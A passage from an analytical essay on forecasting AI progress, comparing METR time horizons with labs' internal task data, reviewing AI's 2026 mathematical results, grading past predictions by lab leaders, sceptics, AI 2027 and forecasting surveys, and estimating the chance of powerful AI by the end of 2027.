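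Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and limits. The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data in a comparison that implies an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on Google's internal work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI is automating some components while humans remain involved.

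According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without intervention, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.

### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

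*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) checks two kinds of forecast by dividing each by the 80% horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google. One estimates METR's time horizon from a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. The other is the original *AI 2027* scenario.

| Estimate at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the index, for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
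| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the index, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

We can check the last row using the estimate for the best model, which was 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives nine minutes for Google. The 12 minutes is reasonably close to the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's success rates, so the ratio of 133 is at least plausible.

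Exponential growth makes up for even ratios this large fairly quickly. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A factor of 177 takes about 27 months. The delay would be longer if performance on real work also improves more slowly than test results, as Naam argues. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either forecast implied.

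One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure. An error of a few index points would change the estimated horizon a lot, but by the conversion in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the error would have to exceed 20 points to account for a factor of 33. That is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap also appears without the index. GPT-6 Astra's rough 80% horizon, based on METR's tests, is four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes.

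Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, but its lead could account for a factor of about four at most. It could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with the agents used at OpenAI and Google, but it cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which concern each company's own model.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to make a bad idea work. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a model's success rate falls with task length the way Claude Opus 4.6's does, that higher requirement makes its 80% horizon ten times shorter. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

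Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. If the same 15% of tasks were impossible, that horizon would fall by a little under half. But the gap at 50% is also wide. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data.

Much of that gap may come from whose time the researchers are measuring. Given how much faster METR's own engineers were, a task that takes an outsider 40 hours might take someone who knows the code two to eight. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, this difference alone could explain most of the factor of 18. But the evidence for the engineers' advantage comes from a handful of problems in one codebase, and the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

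Naam is right that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job people can hand to an agent. There is less reason to doubt the chart's growth rate, because the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks seems to have doubled in about five months, which is within the range of doubling times METR has found on its tests.

A forecast depends heavily on its starting point. Going from an 80% horizon of 12 minutes to one of 80 hours takes 8.6 doublings. Counting from October 2026, agents would reach 80 hours around May 2029 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in late 2031 if it doubles every seven months. The same calculation from METR's tests gave March 2028 and May 2029. If impossible requests have made the 12-minute figure ten times too short, the 3.6-month doubling time would instead give a date of about May 2028.

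### Work that depends on judgment

All these time horizons concern tasks for which someone could decide whether the agent had succeeded. METR's November update also included tasks where the quality of the result is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used a similar task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning with rated arguments (METR, 2026).

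News reports give conflicting impressions of how well the models designed tests. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Faisal writes that no model "cleared the bar" on work that needs judgment. But METR itself describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", a phrase Newsroom America also quotes. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar".

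METR's wording is safer to repeat than Faisal's, and the two are hard to reconcile. METR's wording doesn't necessarily contradict the statement that none of the designs was useful, since a competent design might still be no use to researchers who already have better ideas. So models improved at this work within a year but had not yet produced a test that METR's staff wanted to use.

Nobody can turn that improvement into a doubling time, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranks without a unit, and other researchers might set the threshold differently. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting powerful AI, because they have the least trend data on the kind of work most likely to delay it.

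Claude Mythos 5 showed poor judgment on an open-ended research task in METR's June evaluation. It focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September METR had a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

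OpenAI interviewed some of its own researchers, who had similar complaints. They criticised the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop", or careless AI output. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

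The computer scientist Narayanan expects people to remain necessary for a different reason. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the work between the tasks, which is hard to write down but essential, and progress would depend on how fast they could do it. He points to programming, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet those companies release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is still unclear.

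He explains why a model could pass every test and still leave a research group with plenty to do. His argument is less persuasive as a case for a permanent limit, because researchers have begun to delegate some of the work between tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run next. A model that still needed people to connect all of its tasks would not meet Amodei's requirement of autonomy.

### The mathematical results of 2026

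Outside tests, AI's most impressive achievements of 2026 are in mathematics. One is the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. In September, OpenAI noted that an internal model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

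Anthropic's agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. They had to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a program to check every step, but they didn't have to discover whether the theorem was true. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents did this in 11 days under one researcher.

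Each of these problems has an exact statement and a clear standard of success. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. Once Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to trust the model that wrote it, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

A model can also be less reliable when its answers can be checked quickly and with certainty. If a team of agents fails 999 times and succeeds once, the checker identifies the correct proof, and the failures don't make it less valid. But a company that asks an agent to plan a factory cannot build a thousand versions to find the best one. This is why a model can prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while agents at the same company fail most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers give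 them. Researchers making an ordinary request can expect OpenAI's success rates, because the proofs show the best that AI can do with many attempts.

Mathematical proofs that a computer hasn't checked are less reliable. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised fourteen others. People caught the error quickly because anyone who follows the argument can confirm that a sign is wrong, whereas a mistaken judgment about which drug to develop might take ten years to discover.

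The results are still strong evidence for the mathematical part of Amodei's forecast, since AI has produced work that would win a human the highest prizes. The Fermat project is also evidence that AI can work autonomously for long periods and that copies can work together. However, a person directed the agents, and there were dozens of them, far fewer than the millions in Amodei's definition.

People had also chosen the problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had established its importance before any model attempted it. These proofs are therefore not evidence that AI can come up with new questions, an ability Hassabis thinks today's systems lack, or that it can write an extremely good novel or run a biology laboratory better than a Nobel laureate. A reader who gives Amodei full credit for mathematics could still reasonably doubt that AI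 will reach the same level in most of the other fields by 2028.

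## Checking forecasters against their past predictions

Lab leaders and their critics have predicted dates for AI progress for years, and many of those dates have passed. Comparing the predictions with what happened shows which kinds tend to come true on time, and whether forecasters usually expect progress too early or too late.

### How to grade a prediction

The grader should choose the predictions before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every dated claim from a person's interviews in one year. The grader records each prediction in its original words with its calendar deadline, then marks it right, late, wrong or untestable. "Late" means the event happened after the deadline, and "untestable" means the claim is too vague to check. Predictions about AI's capabilities, its use and its effects get separate grades.

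Only predictions whose deadline has passed should count. Suppose optimists predict that AI will do various things by 2029, and sceptics predict that it won't. Before the deadline, a prediction can be settled only if AI does the thing in question, which makes the optimists right and the sceptics wrong. Grading these predictions in 2026 would therefore show only hits among the optimists and only misses among the sceptics, even if the two groups were equally good at forecasting.

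When a forecaster states probabilities, the Brier score gives a finer grade. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Choosing examples afterwards can make anyone look brilliant or foolish. If 12 of a forecaster's 20 predictions come true, a critic can cite only the eight misses and an admirer only the 12 hits, and every example will be accurate. Fame causes a similar problem, because reporters seek out people whose predictions came true, and those people may have been lucky. If 100 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right.

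The predictions by lab leaders and sceptics graded below are all famous, so we can't use the share that came true to estimate how often such people are right. They are more useful for seeing which part of a prediction failed.

### Lab leaders' predictions that have come due

| Prediction | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: in two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person through an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Capability: probably right |
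| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Use: about on time at Anthropic, late elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Use: late |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Use: right for programming. Effects: late |
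| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant is plausible by September 2026 | September 2026 | Capability: right by OpenAI's own definition |
| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Capability: wrong |

Amodei made the prediction about conversation in an earlier interview with Patel. The closest test came in March 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. An hour gives a judge far more chances to notice something odd, and a model can seem human without seeming well educated. But models improved a great deal in the remaining seventeen months, so "probably right" seems fair.

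Amodei made the prediction about 90% of code in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, and did not limit it to his own company. That October he said it was true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, he said it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it was eleven months old. Counting from the date he remembered would move the deadline from September 2025 to as late as December, so the grader needs the original date.

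The share was much lower elsewhere. Researchers estimated in *Science* that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at the end of 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in April 2025 that AI produced well over 30% of its new code, and by early 2026 the figure was about half. Even Google had reached only about half several months after the deadline, so the prediction was late as Amodei worded it. His other prediction, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, was late too. In June 2026 he wrote only that AI produced most of the code at the leading AI companies.

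Altman made his prediction about agents in *Reflections*, a post on his blog. Programmers did start to use agents in 2025. Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the figure at over $2.5 billion by early February 2026. General-purpose assistants did worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 and advertised by having it book a trip, did not attract many users.

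It is harder to argue that agents materially changed what companies produced that year. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study, published in February 2026, in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought those figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. Large effects on AI companies' own research became visible only in 2026.

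In October 2025, Altman set the goal of building a research intern and called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have one by September 2026, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026). In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI declared the goal met, based on its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month, Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

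To its credit, OpenAI kept the task length the same between March and September, but it changed "autonomous" to "under human direction". The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A human intern who couldn't finish most one-day tasks without help would not be considered ready for longer ones, though real interns do get help. The fairest grade is that the prediction was right by OpenAI's definition, but no one outside the company has confirmed it.

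Musk's record is the easiest to grade. A month after his March 2024 post on X, he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in an interview that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. That moved his deadline to April 2026. In March 2026 the best model still misread about half of the clocks on a test where people misread a tenth, so it was not smarter than humans in every respect. Someone could still defend the prediction by judging AI on mathematics alone, but Musk had not named a field.

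He had also told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. By January 2026, he had moved his date for AI smarter than any single human to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. His date for AI smarter than all of humanity combined had changed less, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

### Sceptics' predictions

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models could not learn basic physical facts from text. For example, he thought that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. His prediction had no deadline, but one counterexample was enough to refute it. He could still be right about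 the vaguer claim that models trained on text have a poor grasp of the physical world in general.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made more checkable predictions than most sceptics. In March 2024 he forecast that the year would bring no massive advance, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He was right about the last two, since GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025 and hallucinations persisted. But OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Epoch AI later found that progress among reasoning models was two to three times as fast as before. His prediction of no massive advance was therefore probably wrong, although the new model wasn't called GPT-5.

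In a 2022 open letter offering Musk a bet, Marcus predicted five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. A single proof does not show that they could do it for any proof, but most proofs are far shorter and easier, so this prediction will probably fail. Another was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus can't get credit for that prediction until 2029.

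More recent forecasts of a slowdown, such as Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, have also done badly so far, though the forecast about reinforcement learning runs until the end of 2027.

Cotra, in her 2020 "Biological Anchors" model, and her critic nostalgebraist were both partly right. In a retrospective quoted by a reader in the discussion of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra had predicted spending on AI and the price of computing fairly well. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain. Nostalgebraist had correctly warned that the complicated model depended on one or two uncertain numbers, but the one nostalgebraist worried about most, the future of Moore's law, was not the one that went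 wrong.

### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

The most thorough grading of an AI forecast comes from the people who made it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes many dated numerical predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared those for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

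The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is roughly 40% of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

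Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the progress the scenario predicts for the 21 months between its publication and January 2027 would take 32 months. The rapid rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

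Other ways of averaging the same predictions give higher figures. The mean over all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so a simple average mostly reflects those predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore averaged within each subject before combining the subjects. If all seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, and the other eight, spread over four subjects, averaged 53% whether weighted by prediction or by subject, this method would lower the overall figure from 75% to 62%. Their choice makes sense because the hard question is how capable a given amount of computing will make AI, but someone who wanted a higher figure could have defended the simple average.

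The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. The best models' 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the project's April 2025 model. But the graph that the project originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and growth was 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The rule about original wording favours using 0.66, because readers saw the published graph, although 1.04 is the better test of the model.

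By Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, AI was also speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. They had since decided that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they thought when they wrote the scenario, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Both the prediction and the figure used to grade it are estimates, and neither was measured.

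They later added that data up to July 2026 suggested a pace of about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions they included and how they averaged them. They had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They disclosed these changes, but because they changed the list after the results were in, the new range is hard to compare with the old 65%. By their calculation, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

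The scenario described the events of 2025 well and later events less well. In it, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among American companies was closer to zero to two months. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

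*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more generous. It found the world about one month behind the scenario, with essentially every prediction for August fulfilled by the end of September. This result is closer to 65% than it seems, because little time had passed. Taking five months to do what the scenario did in four is a pace of 80%, and at that rate the events of January 2027 would happen around June 2027.

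None of these grades tests the scenario's most important claim, that AI will take over AI research and then improve explosively. Before that happens, the scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, with better agents, larger data centres and growing revenue. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful tool for decades could have accepted most of the 2025 predictions, so their accuracy is only weak evidence for one view over the other.

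### How the authors' dates moved

At the launch, *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI to overtake people, while his median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance, had already moved to 2028. The other authors had later medians, and the post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four fifths of the futures they thought possible. Many people read the title of *AI 2027* as its authors' prediction instead.

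The table shows two authors' median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
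|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's median date had moved later by about two and a half years over nine months, then earlier by a similar amount over the next ten.

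Their forecasts for fully automated coding also moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. The ranges around these dates were wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

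Newspapers reported the move to later dates in early 2026 as a retreat from a confident forecast. The AI Futures Project objected that several of them, including the *Guardian*, had compared the forecast's original most likely year with its new median. This comparison makes the change look larger than it was, because the original median was already later than 2027.

A good forecaster can revise a date, but the revisions should not follow a predictable direction. A forecaster who can tell that next month's evidence will probably move the date earlier should move it today. The project's revisions since 2025 meet this standard because they went both ways. But a date that can move by two years within a few months needs a wide margin of error, and this applies to the November dates too.

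Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's forecasts look better than most people's. His median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and had fallen to 2031 by April 2025. If AI of this kind arrives by 2030, Kokotajlo will have been right very early, but so far the only evidence in his favour on this question is that other people have moved towards his forecast.

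### Surveys, superforecasters and Metaculus

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
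| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents did much worse on revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

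The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of four kinds of risk. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median respondent a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The fourth question, about persuasion, became untestable when OpenAI removed that category from its rules. Three questions are far too few to show that anyone is a bad forecaster.

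These respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards it. Accurately predicting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when powerful AI will arrive.

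Forecasts for earlier years were far too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, but the result was 50%. In summer 2022 Lifland moved his median forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2050, after admitting that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

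In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute also asked about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists.

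When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, and they suggest that general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI. But the specialists also thought the outcomes unlikely. Epoch AI mentions a similar result from 2025, in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work.

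The institute's later panel of AI experts, which began in 2025, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Its proof came in November 2026, 14 years before the panel's deadline. The panel had given the event a better than even chance, so its forecast wasn't wrong, but the early proof suggests that experts still expected mathematical progress to be slower than it was, even after the Olympiad result.

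The longest-range forecasts can't be checked yet, so we can see only how they have changed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was 2062, and by April 2026 it was 2032. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

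Metaculus's median forecast for general AI moved 30 years earlier in six years, which suggests the original forecast was probably too late. But we can't yet tell whether the platform is right, and its users may have overreacted to recent progress. Its good calibration on short-term questions doesn't tell us much about this one, because forecasters on those questions can learn from their mistakes within months, but they have had no such feedback on general AI.

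### Which kinds of prediction have come true

Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated measured capabilities and revenue. They made their largest errors about mathematics and, more recently, revenue. Their one-year benchmark predictions were poor in 2021 and good in 2025, perhaps because they had by then seen several surprises. However, both the survey and *AI 2027* overestimated how well models would score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

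Forecasts of AI's use and effects outside the AI industry tended to give dates that were too early. AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic well before it did so at Google, and programmers took up agents before agents changed what most companies produced. The public was also less concerned about AI than forecasters expected. Sceptics have been most accurate on this kind of question, and least accurate when they named a specific thing they said language models could never do.

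Broad predictions that AI would surpass every human have failed each time the predicted date passed, but nearly all the predictions checked so far are Musk's. They show that Musk gives dates that are too early, but they are much weaker evidence about Amodei, whose predictions about narrower abilities were roughly right or came true less than a year late.

This evidence comes from few independent cases. When a new training method makes models better at reasoning, scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity rise together, so one surprise can make several forecasts wrong at once. A common formula for the effective number of independent cases among n forecasts is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the typical correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, the survey's five benchmark questions and the tournament's four AI questions together count as about 1.8 independent cases. The graders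 also overlap, since the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of the survey.

Amodei's most important predictions can't be graded yet, because none of the dates by which he or Anthropic expected powerful AI has passed. The first will be Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027." Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says this forecast is unlikely to come true, but gives the company some credit for making it. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted earlier milestones that outsiders could have graded by now.

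## Putting the evidence together for one forecast

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, so a fair deadline for his view is 31 December 2027. A reader can use Amodei's own odds, the pace at which earlier forecasts came true, and the measured trend to estimate the chance that powerful AI, as he defines it, will exist by that date. Each method needs some inputs that nobody has measured. This section labels these assumptions "illustrative", and readers can replace any they disagree with.

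### Starting from Amodei's own odds

Amodei gave his clearest odds to Patel in February 2026. He put the chance of a country of geniuses at about 50% within "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years, and at 90% within ten.

These words leave open whether the even odds cover arrival at any time up to the end of the period or only arrival within it. They also leave open whether the period ends after two years or three. As an illustrative compromise, suppose the chance reaches 50% after a year and a half, in August 2027. Two more illustrative assumptions complete the curve: a 10% chance that some lasting obstacle prevents powerful AI altogether, and a constant yearly rate of arrival if there is no obstacle. The chance of arrival within t years is then

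P(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−rt))

Setting P(1.5) to 0.5 gives r = 0.54, which means that without an obstacle, powerful AI has a 42% chance of arriving in any given year. By early December 2026 about ten months had passed without it, and about thirteen remained until the end of 2027. The update has three steps:

1. The chance of getting through ten months with no powerful AI was 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.54 × 10/12), or 67%.
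2. The obstacle accounts for 10 of those 67 percentage points, so its probability rises from 10% to about 15%.
3. In the other 85% of cases, the chance of arrival in the next thirteen months is 1 − e^(−0.54 × 13/12), or 44%. Multiplying the two gives about 38%.

In February, the same curve gave a 58% chance that powerful AI would arrive by the end of 2027. The fall to 38% comes entirely from assuming a constant rate, which gave a one-in-three chance of arrival before December 2026, a claim Amodei did not make. If his "one to two years" means that powerful AI was very unlikely to arrive before February 2027, its absence in December 2026 gives almost no reason to lower the forecast. The table shows the results for other illustrative curves.

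| Reading of Amodei's odds | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Constant rate, 50% within a year and a half | 38% |
| Constant rate, 50% within two years | 31% |
| Constant rate, 50% within three years | 22% |
| Nothing in the first year, then 50% spread evenly over the second | 44% |
| Nothing in the first year, then 50% spread evenly over the second and third | 22% |

The last two rows are closer to his words, and they are also the furthest apart. Whether he meant two years or three matters more than the mathematical form of the curve.

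All five figures come from Amodei's odds, adjusted only for the fact that powerful AI had not arrived. He has learned much more than that since February, and by September he was describing progress as "drastically faster", so his odds may have gone up. Because the figures depend on his judgment, a reader who doubts it needs other evidence.

### Correcting for the pace of earlier forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%. If, for illustration, Amodei is too optimistic by the same proportion, the wait he forecasts grows from 1.5 years to between 2 and 2.3 years. The date by which arrival is 50% likely then moves from August 2027 to between February and June 2028. With the constant-rate curve, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls from 38% to about 30%.

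A correction based on lab leaders' own record would be more relevant than this one, which comes from other people's forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months' time tended to take six to 18 months. Multiplying Amodei's year and a half by the same factor of one to three gives a date between August 2027 and August 2030, though the error in six-month forecasts may not carry over to longer ones.

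Todd also found that nearly everyone else, himself included, had underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Anyone who adjusts lab leaders' forecasts for optimism should therefore also adjust most other forecasts toward faster progress.

The pace correction may already be out of date, because it mostly describes a period when AI contributed little to AI research. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven gain at 70%, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. As another illustrative assumption, if progress from December 2026 ran at twice the 75% pace, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 would be about 51%.

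That figure probably counts some of the speed-up twice. Amodei described the gains from coding models as a snowball gathering momentum, so his odds presumably already include some acceleration.

### Extending the trend to a work year

METR's time horizon gives a starting point that doesn't depend on Amodei. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, about 40 hours. For the horizon to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, it must grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings, counted here from 20 November 2026.

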